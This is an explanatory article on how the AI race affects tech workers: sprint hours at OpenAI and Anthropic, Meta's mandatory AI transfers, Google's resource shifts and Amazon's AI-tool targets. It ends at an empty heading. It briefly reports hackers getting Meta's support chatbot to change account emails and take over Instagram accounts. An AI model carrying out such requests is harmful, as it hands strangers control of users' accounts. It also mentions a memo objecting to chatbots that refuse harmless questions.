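# What technology workers say the AI race does to their jobs, and what it shows about how AI companies are run

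## The companies, the competition and the kinds of pressure

The AI race is the competition among companies to release more capable AI models and products before their rivals do. It took its present shape after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some employees of these companies say the race has made their jobs worse, with longer hours, transfers at short notice, rushed releases and less time to work carefully. In August 2026, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC about working weeks of more than 90 hours, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026).

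Long hours are not new in technology, and by themselves they would mainly concern the people who work them. Long hours at AI companies draw wider attention because the employees build and test systems that their employers consider potentially dangerous. If rushing makes the testing worse, people outside the companies also face some of the risk.

### Which companies

The complaints come mainly from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions instead of doing one fixed task. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude, do little else. Google and Meta are also frontier AI companies, but they earn most of their money from advertising and employ many people on search, phones and social networks. Amazon and Microsoft earn most of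 theirs from retail, software and renting out computers. Both build some models of their own, but Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

How the race affects workers depends on how much of their company's work involves AI models. At Anthropic, nearly every job depends on the next model. An engineer on Google Maps may never work on a model, and may notice the race only when Google moves colleagues or machines to an AI project.

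A company's source of income probably also affects how much a late release hurts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that assembling the data, labour and computing power for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm with advertising profits can carry that cost through a bad quarter more easily than a firm that has only models to sell. Still, large firms do not feel safe. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's management declared a "code red" emergency inside the company, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of search.

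### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI development as a sequence of stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to turn that data into a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished behaviour. In post-training, they refine the model, alternating between adjustments and tests until the results meet their specification. They then combine it with a chat interface, content filters and other software, release the system, and continue to monitor and update it.

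Before a release, companies also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Part of this work is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards.

A sprint is a period of intense work before a release, lasting from days to several weeks. Sprints happen in the later stages of development because post-training is highly labour-intensive, so extra hours can bring the release date forward. Longer hours do little to shorten pre-training, because its pace depends largely on chips. The final safety tests also happen in these later stages, so someone who wants an earlier launch and someone who wants another week of testing are bargaining over the same days.

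A rival's launch can upset that bargain. Customers compare models and can switch, so a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

OpenAI's behaviour at the end of 2025 is a useful case because the company disputes part of the account. Google released its Gemini 3 model in November. Fortune (2025) reported that on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to staff and called for more resources for ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed several other projects to free people and computing power. It released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

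The deadline seems to have moved because a rival had launched. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied this. She told reporters on the day of the release that the model had been in development for many months, and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for the timing (Fortune, 2025). Her denial is plausible, since no company trains a model in ten days. But managers can decide in ten days how many people finish a nearly ready model and how long the last checks take, and her account doesn't rule that out.

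Release dates can also move later. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and admit customers one by one because of security concerns. Two months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new safeguards that were affecting the speed of its work. They followed early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's own rules.

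### Three complaints under one headline

Workers' complaints about AI have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another, but press reports tend to treat them all as one grievance. One TechSpot article grouped together people who work weekends to finish a model, people whose managers expect more from them now that AI tools can do part of the work, and a former Google engineer who says his systems failed more often after the company shifted hardware to AI.

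Pressure to ship means demands that staff build and release AI models or features faster. Suppose an engineer expects to release a coding model on the 30th of the month. A rival launches one on the 2nd, and her manager moves the date to the 16th. She works two weekends in a row, and her team spends two days instead of six on the last round of tests.

Pressure to use AI tools means that employers demand that staff do their own work with AI and produce more as a result. For example, a programmer who maintains payroll software might receive an AI coding assistant along with a new target of twenty finished tasks a week, up from ten. She could face this pressure at an insurance company, even if no rival had launched anything.

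The remaining complaint comes from people who don't work on AI but whose teams lose staff, computing power and budget to it. For example, five engineers who run a photo-storage service might take turns, a week at a time, answering alarms at night. If two of them move to an AI project and nobody replaces them, the other three have night duty every third week instead of every fifth. They also have to work with ageing machines, because the new ones went to AI. The two who moved may have a complaint too if nobody asked them first; Meta workers called such a transfer being "drafted".

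Pressure to ship and the diversion of resources are direct effects of competition over AI. Without rivals, the manager in the first example would have no reason to bring the date forward, and the photo service would probably keep more of its people because it would be in less of a hurry to staff its AI projects. Pressure to use AI tools comes from an employer's decision about what to do with a new technology, and employers with no part in the race make that decision too. The payroll programmer's target would stay at twenty even without the race, because her employer gains from the extra output no matter who else sells AI models.

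Inside the AI companies, competition and the use of AI coding tools reinforce each other. Faster programming can mean earlier releases, and a company that sells a coding tool has an interest in showing that its own engineers rely on it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers add to the company's shared software, and that they added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. TweakTown, a technology news site, linked those gains to higher expectations of staff. The figures measure the amount of code, which is a poor guide to hours worked or quality, and they don't show what managers do with the time saved. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI encouraged other companies to try a four-day week at full pay, arguing that AI would soon speed up much of their work.

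In 2024 an AI specialist at Google complained to the broadcaster CNBC about rising workload and speed while the company was cutting staff, according to The Decoder's *AI specialists frustrated with intense market pressure and "AI hype"*. Google declined to comment. The AI race may explain the speed, but cutting staff would increase the workload of those who remained even without the race.

### What can stop a release

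Internal governance is the set of rules, roles and reporting lines a company uses to decide what to build, test, delay or release. Its parts differ considerably in what they can prevent. The table shows the general pattern, but the details vary by company.

| Part | What it is | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The chief executive and senior managers, who set dates and assign staff and computing power | Any training run or release |
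| Board | The directors, who oversee the chief executive and can usually replace them | In principle, anything leadership can stop, if the directors learn of the problem in time |
| Safety team | Staff who test models for dangerous behaviour and design safeguards | A release, where leadership has given the team a veto; elsewhere it can only advise |
| Safety framework | The company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold | A release or further development, as long as leadership keeps to the policy |
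| System card | The safety report that a company publishes with a new model | Nothing directly, though the prospect of publication may discourage a company from skipping tests |
| Internal reporting channel | A route for raising a danger with someone other than one's own manager | A manager's attempt to bury a warning, but not the release itself |

Only leadership and the board can order a halt, and leadership usually makes the final decision. Other parts of the company supply information or hold leadership to promises it has made. Some of these promises are strong on paper. OpenAI, for example, commits to halting further development at the highest danger level in its framework until its safeguards meet a set standard. But the *International AI Safety Report* found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

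Rushing could do damage even if nobody breaks a rule. The team that had two days for its tests instead of six still reports its results, the company still publishes the system card, and the danger threshold stays the same. But the executives who approve the release know less about the model than they would have two weeks later.

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so public release is not the only decision that needs a check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. On that view, a system card published at launch comes too late to govern some important decisions.

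### Why workers speak anonymously

Most current employees who talk to reporters about these things withhold their names. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover information such as release schedules and failed tests. An employee who breaks an agreement risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit.

Pay is another reason. Technology workers often receive part of their pay in company shares, which the employer hands over in portions over several years. Workers who lose their jobs early usually forfeit the remaining portions. Shares can keep people quiet even where no contract does, because shareholders lose money if public criticism lowers the price. While a company is private, staff often need its consent to sell their shares.

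Whistleblower protections are laws or policies that forbid punishing workers who report dangers or wrongdoing. They give only partial reassurance, because they are usually meant to let people report risks to the authorities. It is much less clear whether they would cover talking to a journalist about weekend shifts.

Recent events have given workers more reason to fear dismissal. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said its investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside company procedures and broke its trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the three worked on safety and had allegedly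 passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. By OpenAI's account, it punished a breach of security, not an opinion, and nothing in the case concerns complaints about working hours. That distinction may not reassure colleagues who are considering talking to a reporter.

Readers cannot check an anonymous speaker's job, seniority or grudges, or tell whether two news outlets have quoted the same person. Having many sources helps somewhat. Mills drew on more than two dozen, too many to dismiss as one unhappy employee, though some of them worked outside the two companies. But more sources do not remove self-selection bias, because contented staff have less reason to call a reporter. Named critics have often already left, which frees them to talk but also makes them unrepresentative. The companies add to the imbalance by saying little. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond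 to the BBC's questions in August 2026, and Meta and Google declined to comment, which is not evidence for either side.

### Two questions

A worker's report of a 70-hour week can show that the AI race has made work harder only if there is something to compare it with, such as the same job before the race or similar jobs at firms outside it. The comparison also has to separate the effects of the race from those of layoffs, AI tools and the industry's habit of long hours, which began well before ChatGPT.

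David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, argues that this pressure harms decisions about safety because the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI answers that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Evidence that staff are exhausted would not settle the disagreement, because their executives may still postpone a model when the tests look bad. Anthropic, for example, says it delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Executives could also choose profits over safety, as employees told Mills they feared, at a company where staff work normal hours. Showing harm requires evidence about particular decisions, such as a test that staff cut short, a warning that never reached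 the people in charge, or a launch date kept against the safety team's advice.

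## What workers told reporters

The fullest recent accounts come from interviews that the BBC published on 10 August 2026 with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. TechSpot's report on the interviews names only one speaker, Amin Shali, who left Google in May. The others, who spoke anonymously, include a former technical employee of OpenAI, one current and one former employee of Meta, and staff who described working hours at Anthropic. None of the four companies commented.

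### Hours at OpenAI and Anthropic

The headline figure of more than 90 hours a week refers to sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ninety hours is almost thirteen hours a day, seven days a week. How long people kept this up is less clear. TechSpot describes sprints that last for weeks, with more than 90 hours of work in each week. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, which draws on the same BBC story, says separately that some sprints lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. The second account is safer to rely on because it doesn't say that anyone worked those hours for weeks in a row.

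The former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours in most weeks, not only during sprints, until they left in 2025. "You go in on Saturday or Sunday just to catch up," they said, or to check that nothing had broken. These ordinary weeks may be more informative than the sprints. The weekend work could be a sign that the company had grown faster than its staff could keep its systems running, as easily as a sign that it was racing to launch.

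The same person described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. Reviews like these can push people to work longer hours without being ordered to. If managers decide who stays by comparing an engineer who works 45 hours a week with colleagues who work 70, she has a reason to come in on Saturday. The Asia Business Daily notes that US federal law sets no limit on weekly hours for employees aged 16 and over.

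Several outlets, including Allwork.Space in *AI promised a four-day workweek* (2026), repeated the former employee's statement that OpenAI never tried the four-day week it was urging on other companies. But this person left in 2025, and OpenAI made that recommendation in 2026. So they can say that nobody at OpenAI worked four days a week in their time, but not whether the company has since followed its own advice.

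The former employee now works at an AI startup, usually for 50 to 60 hours a week, which is at least ten fewer than at OpenAI, and for longer during sprints. This is the closest the BBC's material comes to a controlled comparison, because the person and the field are the same. It suggests that OpenAI demanded more than the general habits of the field would explain. The comparison can't be used to judge jobs outside the AI race, because both employers are in it. Startups don't reliably demand fewer hours, either. Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, that weeks of 80 hours or more, including weekends, were becoming normal across AI startups.

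### Meta's draft

The two Meta workers who spoke to the BBC complained mainly about consent. They said the company "drafted" people onto AI teams with little warning. "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," the former employee said. Some of the new teams built AI systems for software engineering, and others built the infrastructure for measuring how well a model does a person's job. Workers described working late nights and weekends, and feeling on call even when they were not working. The former employee said the work had no clear end.

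Meta's own memos leaked, so this account does not depend on two anonymous people. Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) describes how the transfers went from voluntary to mandatory. Maher Saba, the vice president in charge of a new unit called Applied AI Engineering, asked for volunteers in March. In April he wrote that the unit was one of the company's highest priorities, that Meta was moving its strongest people there, and that "the transfers aren't optional". A larger round of transfers followed in May, when Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff that 7,000 of them would move to several new AI groups, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). She expected the smaller teams to be more productive and to "make the work more rewarding".

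Many of those who moved did not find it rewarding. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers went into Applied AI, that most of them learned of it from a surprise email, and that the alternative was to leave the company. One engineer told Wired that the unit was "literally the gulag". The staff had to write coding puzzles that Meta's models could not yet solve. Meta needed hard problems because a model learns little from those it already solves, and new ones because a model may have memorised answers that are online. It decided that its own engineers were the best people to write them. Contractors do similar work elsewhere for a fraction of the pay, and engineers who had expected to do advanced research took the assignment as a demotion.

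In June a Meta employee interrupted a company livestream open to thousands of staff and demanded that the hosts pass on an insult to a senior executive, according to a recording that Wired heard (Stan, 2026, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*). Zuckerberg admitted in a memo that Meta had made mistakes in how it reshaped its workforce around AI (Reuters, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift*). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been" and that the company had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the Applied AI unit to the people it had put there.

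Bosworth apologised for how the reorganisation was explained, but the company largely stood by the reorganisation, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. It offered to limit managers to about 20 direct reports, where some had 50, to let Applied AI engineers apply for other jobs at Meta, and to stock office kitchens better. Late in June it went further and told staff in a memo that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about joining the work. A spokesperson presented this as added flexibility.

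About six weeks before the BBC published its interviews, Meta ended the rule that nobody could refuse a reassignment. TechSpot mentions that Meta had softened its approach, and adds that many people were already in their new posts. The former employee's "you can't say no" is a fair description of April to June 2026, and Saba's memo supports it, but Meta no longer assigned people that way in August. It is unclear how much the reversal helped those who had already moved, since an engineer whose old team has shrunk may have little to go back to.

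### Teams that lost people and machines

Shali complained that the race damaged work unrelated to AI models. He told the BBC that Google's internal engineering systems began to fail more often, and that Google had shifted processing units and memory storage to AI projects. Engineers on other teams dealt with the disruption, often by working through the night. His sleep and health have improved since he left. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* quotes him as saying that if AI is doing so much, "many more people should at least have better health and better sleep".

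Shali gave his own name, which lends his account some weight because former colleagues could contradict him in public. Still, he is one person, and the link he draws between moving the machines and the breakdowns is his own interpretation. Systems can also fail more often because a company has laid off the people who understood them, or because engineers are adding code faster than anyone reviews it. Shali also blames the way big employers rely on AI tools, which he said "creates a bad culture" and puts too much strain on engineers. Google's failure logs and hardware records could show whether breakdowns rose after the machines moved, but Google has not discussed them.

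Orosz, in *The Pulse*, estimates that Meta's product and infrastructure teams lost 20 to 30% of their engineers to AI data work at around the time that layoffs removed another tenth. Some teams shrank by 30 to 40% and struggled to cope. He spoke to teams that had lost key engineers who knew things about the systems that nobody else did. His rule of thumb is that a team needs at least six engineers sharing night duty if they are to take every alarm seriously. A team of eight that loses a third of its members falls below that number. By August, Orosz reported, even engineers whom Meta had not moved were starting to interview elsewhere.

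Orosz links the cuts to a string of outages, including one in which anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email address on it. According to Tech Brew, hackers exploited the chatbot in June, after the transfers, but Meta had launched it in March, before the first compulsory transfers, so the flaw may have been there from the start. A better-staffed team might have caught it in April or May, but a launch rushed by pressure to ship is at least as good an explanation as missing staff.

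### What CNBC heard in 2024

In May 2024, two years before the BBC's story, CNBC interviewed AI engineers at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and some smaller firms. An Amazon engineer said he received an assignment on a Friday night that was due at 6 a.m. on Monday. He abandoned his out-of-town guests to work through the weekend, then learned that the company had "deprioritized" the project. He withheld his name for fear of retaliation, according to a summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. VCPost's *AI Engineers Experience Burnout as Companies Push for Quick AI Rollouts* (2024) presents the incident as part of a wider complaint that much of the work was done to please investors and met no real need of users.

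An engineer at a large internet company told CNBC that teams built demos in a few weeks for managers and investors and never touched them again. Plans changed every two weeks, yet everyone ended up building the same thing. A Microsoft employee said that projects using large language models displaced cheaper, more efficient solutions that did not use AI. The Decoder reports that an Amazon engineer had to write thousands of lines of code for AI products without any testing in place, which risked faulty software and calls at night to fix it. Tsai and Chen add in *AI rush sparks workplace woes* that Amazon was hurrying to catch up with Microsoft and OpenAI, and that people with no relevant experience were suddenly working on AI.

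Amazon replied that this was one employee's opinion and did not represent everyone's experience at the company. Amazon is right that one account can't represent everyone, but it did not deny to CNBC that the engineer's team lacked tests or that the lost weekend happened. CNBC said it had found an industry-wide trend by talking to numerous sources and experts. Microsoft and Google declined to comment.

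Google employees told CNBC that their work was like "building the plane while flying it", but some also said that faster schedules were understandable in such a competitive field. That concession to their employer makes their testimony more believable than pure complaint.

In the same period an AI researcher, Viviane Ghaderi, sued Amazon over her dismissal. Tsai and Chen say she alleged that the company broke its own copyright rules to strengthen its position in generative AI. No court finding is implied by her allegation, but she made it under her own name, and Amazon has to respond to a lawsuit, while it can decline to answer a reporter.

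In 2026 workers again described weekends in the office, night-time repairs and transfers into AI work that they had not asked for, but they complained much less about waste. In 2024 engineers resented giving up a weekend for something nobody would use, while the former Meta employee in 2026 was troubled that the work might succeed: "You're literally working in teams of people trying to replicate humans doing jobs." The workers who spoke to reporters in 2024 came largely from big firms that were chasing OpenAI. By 2026 they included people at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most associated with long hours.

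These reports don't show that conditions got worse. Google was the only company where both the BBC and CNBC talked to people, and no one measured the same workers' hours at both dates. TweakTown would need that measurement to support its statement that the builders of AI are "working harder than ever."

### Amazon and the pressure to use AI tools

The clearest accounts of pressure to use AI tools come from Amazon, and most of the workers quoted do not build AI models. In late 2025, three employees told the Guardian that they felt growing pressure to use AI to work faster. eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* reports that one of them, a software engineer with more than two years at the company, had heard that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools". She did not think the tools made the team that much more productive.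 Landymore's *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark* reports that Amazon programmers also told the New York Times that they had been ordered to use AI and given tighter deadlines, and that some said the job was beginning to feel like work in one of the company's warehouses.

In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. She interviewed more than half a dozen Amazon employees in jobs from software engineering to user research. According to People Matters, they said managers routinely asked whether staff could do a task with AI, even when AI did not suit it. A software engineer in the retail division, whom the article calls Denny, blamed this pressure for "worse quality code" and extra work. Another employee estimated that the tools worked properly about one time in three, and said checking and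 correcting the output often took longer than doing the task herself.

Whether a tool that works one time in three wastes time depends on how long a failed attempt takes to spot. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and trying it with AI takes 25 minutes, including the check. If the attempt works, the employee is done after those 25 minutes, but if it fails, she still has an hour's work ahead. The average is 65 minutes, slightly worse than not using the tool. If quicker checking cut the attempt to 15 minutes, the average would fall to 55 and the tool would help a little. Her estimate is therefore consistent with her complaint, but a colleague whose work is easier to check could honestly report that the tool saves time. The estimate dates from March 2026, and later tools may do better. Whatever the average gain, workers whose own tools did not double their output would have reason to object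 to a demand that they double it.

Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload* reports the same interviews alongside a study of workloads, and researchers at UC Berkeley found a similar pattern at another US technology company. Targets for AI use give employees a reason to use it where it does no good, and Meta's experience suggests how such targets can backfire. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta had pushed employees to hit targets for AI use. By June, according to the State of AI, Meta had moved to cap that use after it got out of control.

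Fear of speaking up is part of the pressure. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some of the most coveted jobs in America aren’t safe anymore*, a programme manager at Microsoft said that leaders exaggerated what AI could do while cutting jobs, raising their expectations and leaving the remaining staff to take on the extra work. "If you say anything negative about AI, it's death for your career," he said, on condition of anonymity. Microsoft declined to comment on its AI initiatives. It is hard to tell how much of his extra work is due to AI. Daniel Keum, who studies labour markets at Columbia Business School, told the paper that the industry's cuts probably come partly from restructuring around AI and partly from ending projects that companies took on while expanding during the pandemic. Amazon says that AI was not the reason for its job cuts.

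More than 1,000 Amazon employees took the less risky course of signing an open letter together. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*, reports that they warned of "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth". With so many signatures, unease at Amazon is hard to dismiss as one employee's opinion. But the signers are well under 1% of the company's office staff, and people sign for different reasons. Someone worried about how much electricity data centres use may have no complaint about her own hours. The letter also doesn't confirm what the Amazon engineer told CNBC in 2024 about missing tests.

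### People who choose the hours

Some of the people who work the longest weeks say they want to. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2025, reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025). Several of the researchers compared the situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, no longer had time for social media and got the same pleasure from reading his colleagues' theories on the company's messaging system. In the copy of the article on the digital newsstand Magzter, he called the advances in AI "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now".

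Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Journal that everyone was working all the time and that there seemed to be no "natural stopping point". She added that researchers have good ideas, know they are competing against time, and do not want to leave the ideas unexplored. According to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, many of those interviewed said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they also said repeatedly that they worked these hours by choice.

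Both statements can be true, and seniority probably explains part of the difference from the BBC's accounts. A leading researcher picks the question, gets credit for the answer, and could find another job within days. An engineer who comes in on Sunday to check whether something has broken has less say over the work, gets less credit, and would take longer to find another job. Even the researcher's choice is hard to separate from pressure, because the value of an idea depends on reaching it before a rival does. Some of the people who choose to work 90 hours a week might choose 60 if every lab slowed down together.

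Pay also explains some of the willingness to work these hours. A person who owns shares in a fast-growing AI company can gain a great deal from a successful launch, and may think a few brutal years are worth it. Economists would expect employers who demand unusual hours to pay more for them, and these employers do pay extremely well. High pay best justifies the hours for people who knew the terms when they signed. Meta's conscripts were also well paid, but Meta changed the job after they had taken it, and the pay did not stop the revolt. Even if high pay makes long hours fair, it does not help a tired engineer work carefully at the end of a 90-hour week.

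Leaving a bad job has become harder. The Inquirer notes that unemployed Americans had been out of work for an average of 24.4 weeks in December 2025, up from 19.5 weeks three years earlier. That average covers all occupations, and an experienced AI researcher would find work much sooner. For an ordinary software engineer during layoffs, "join or leave" is less of a choice than it would have been in 2021.

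### How much interviews can prove

The same interviews often appear in several outlets. TechSpot, TweakTown, Allwork.Space and the Asia Business Daily all retell the BBC's story, which readers could mistake for four separate investigations. Judging by TechSpot's version, the BBC's accounts could come from as few as five people. The table cites the outlets that did the original reporting.

| Original reporting | Who spoke | Main pressure described |
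|---|---|---|
| CNBC, May 2024 | Engineers and other staff at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller firms | Pressure to ship |
| Wall Street Journal, October 2025 | Named researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with other researchers and executives | Pressure to ship, partly self-imposed |
| Guardian, late 2025 and March 2026 | Three Amazon employees, then more than half a dozen | Pressure to use AI tools |
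| Reuters, Bloomberg, Wired and Business Insider, April to June 2026 | Meta executives in memos, and Meta staff | Diversion of staff to AI |
| BBC, August 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic | One anonymous former OpenAI employee and other unnamed staff | Pressure to ship |
| BBC, August 2026: Meta and Google | Two anonymous Meta workers, and Amin Shali | Diversion of staff and machines to AI |

None of these outlets drew a random sample. Discontented staff are more likely to come forward, and reporters add to this bias by finding sources through contacts, tips and messages to people who have recently changed jobs. But if the Microsoft manager is right that criticism can hurt a career, some unhappy staff stay silent, which could make workers seem more content than they are. Researchers who praise the pace under their own names are no more representative than the critics, because current employees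 usually need their employer's permission to give an interview.

The figures for hours are also rough. Salaried engineers rarely fill in timesheets, and someone recalling a job a year after leaving may remember the worst months best. A person who reports 70 hours a week may have worked 60 or 75. People also differ on whether to count time when they were on call but had no work to do, which matters for the Meta staff who felt on call all the time.

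Even so, the accounts of long weeks are credible. People at different companies, talking to different reporters two years apart, describe weekend work and night repairs in similar terms. Most had little to gain by lying, and some defend the hours they describe. The accounts are not fully independent, because Meta staff share jokes on internal channels and read press coverage of their revolt, so words like "drafted" spread. But shared vocabulary cannot explain why a DeepMind researcher who chose her hours and a former OpenAI employee describe such similar weeks.

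This kind of agreement is good evidence that something happens, but readers can't infer much from it about how often. Suppose that 5% of the engineers at a company work 90-hour sprints. A reporter who talked to fifty engineers chosen at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. If half the engineers worked such sprints, the chance would be nearly 100%. The same quotation could come from either company, though they would be very different places to work. Reporters also look for people with grievances, which raises the odds further and makes the quotation even weaker evidence about the rest of the staff. Reporters could help by publishing how many people they asked and how many described an ordinary week.

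Only the accounts of Meta's draft include a count of the people affected, and that count comes from management. Gale put the number of reassignments at 7,000 in a memo, and Saba settled in another whether people could refuse. Anonymous engineers, however many, could not have established either point as firmly. Neither memo indicates how many of the 7,000 then worked nights.

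## What executives asked for

Executives' memos can settle some questions that interviews leave open, as Gale's and Saba's did for Meta's draft. A memo is good evidence of what its author wanted, which project came first and which rival the author blamed for the hurry, but poor evidence of what happened next. If an executive asks a team for 60 hours a week, some may work 45 and others 80, and readers of the memo can't tell whether any of them worked carefully.

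### Sixty hours at Google

In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to the staff who build Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. The New York Times first reported on the leaked memo, and The Verge then printed the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*.

Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as smart as humans. He called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and recommended coming to the office at least every weekday. Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, notes that Google's official policy still required only three days in the office. Brin had a seat on the board but no executive post, so he was giving advice. That advice was still hard to ignore, because he is a founder and added that colleagues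 who do "the bare minimum" demoralise everyone else.

Brin also warned that people who work far more than 60 hours "can burn out or lose creativity", so his memo doesn't support 90-hour weeks. He complained that a number of staff worked less than 60 hours, which is a rare hint about actual hours on Google's most important AI project. But he gave no figures, and a boss who wants longer hours may overestimate how many people work less.

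Brin's demand for speed was partly about tools. For example, he objected to waiting 20 minutes to run a small program. He also asked staff to make sure every test and data source worked properly, so he wasn't asking for careless work. The line about "nanny products" is more worrying. He thought Google's products had too many "filters and punts", a punt being a refusal or an evasive answer. The Verge took this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails, but it could also be a complaint about a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. Brin didn't name a filter to remove or a safety test to skip, so the memo doesn't show that Google weakened a safeguard.

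### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI has not published Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December 2025. The Information and the Wall Street Journal described it and quoted parts, so the rest may contain caveats they did not report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds some independent confirmation, citing a source who said Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

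Altman told staff that ChatGPT had to improve so that OpenAI would not fall behind competitors like Google and Anthropic, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). He wanted it to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. To free people for this work, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. He also set up daily calls for the teams responsible and encouraged temporary transfers, according to The AI Track's *Sam Altman Declares “Code Red” as OpenAI Confronts Rising Pressure*.

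The daily calls resemble the "crisis meetings" that a former OpenAI employee described to the BBC, although that person left in 2025, possibly before December. The memo is less informative about workload. Simo told Fortune and other outlets that a code red signals where to concentrate resources and what can wait. By her account, it reduces pressure on some teams and increases it on others. An engineer on Pulse might have had less work in December, or might have been temporarily reassigned to ChatGPT.

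The code red's effect on the release of GPT-5.2 is harder to establish. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* cites The Verge's report that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th. Simo denied that the code red set the date, and OpenAI executives said outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it existed before the memo.

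Altman's memo partly supports her account. According to Search Engine Land, he told staff in it that a new reasoning model would arrive the following week, so if OpenAI did move the date, it had probably done so before he declared the code red. Competition could still have been the reason, because Google had released Gemini 3 in November.

In *When Speed Beats Perfection*, Garner repeats a more serious claim, that some employees wanted more time for GPT-5.2 and management overruled them. He is a commentator citing an unnamed report, and he doesn't explain what the employees wanted the time for. Refusing them time for safety tests would matter much more than refusing them time to polish the model's answers. Simo said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

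### A week off

In mid-2025 OpenAI stopped most of its operations for a week. The Decoder cites a Wired report that some employees had been working up to 80 hours a week. Windows Central's *Can OpenAI’s mandatory week-long break fend off Meta’s $100 million talent grab?* attributes the account of long hours to employees who spoke to Wired anonymously. The 80-hour figure did not come from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, though retellings often place it beside a leaked memo from him. Chen was writing about Meta's attempts to hire OpenAI's researchers, and he told staff that the company was reviewing their pay.

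The break is better evidence of strain than anything Chen wrote. Stopping for a week sets a company back in a race, so managers probably wouldn't do it unless they thought people needed rest or might leave. Both seem likely here. The break made up for little of the extra work. Someone who works 80 hours a week works 40 more than the standard, so a week off makes up for only one week at that pace.

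OpenAI gave staff a week of rest, but one leader warned them that Meta "will take advantage" of the shutdown to press them with offers, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI Forces Week-Long Shutdown to Counter Meta’s Aggressive Talent Raid*.

### Orders to use AI

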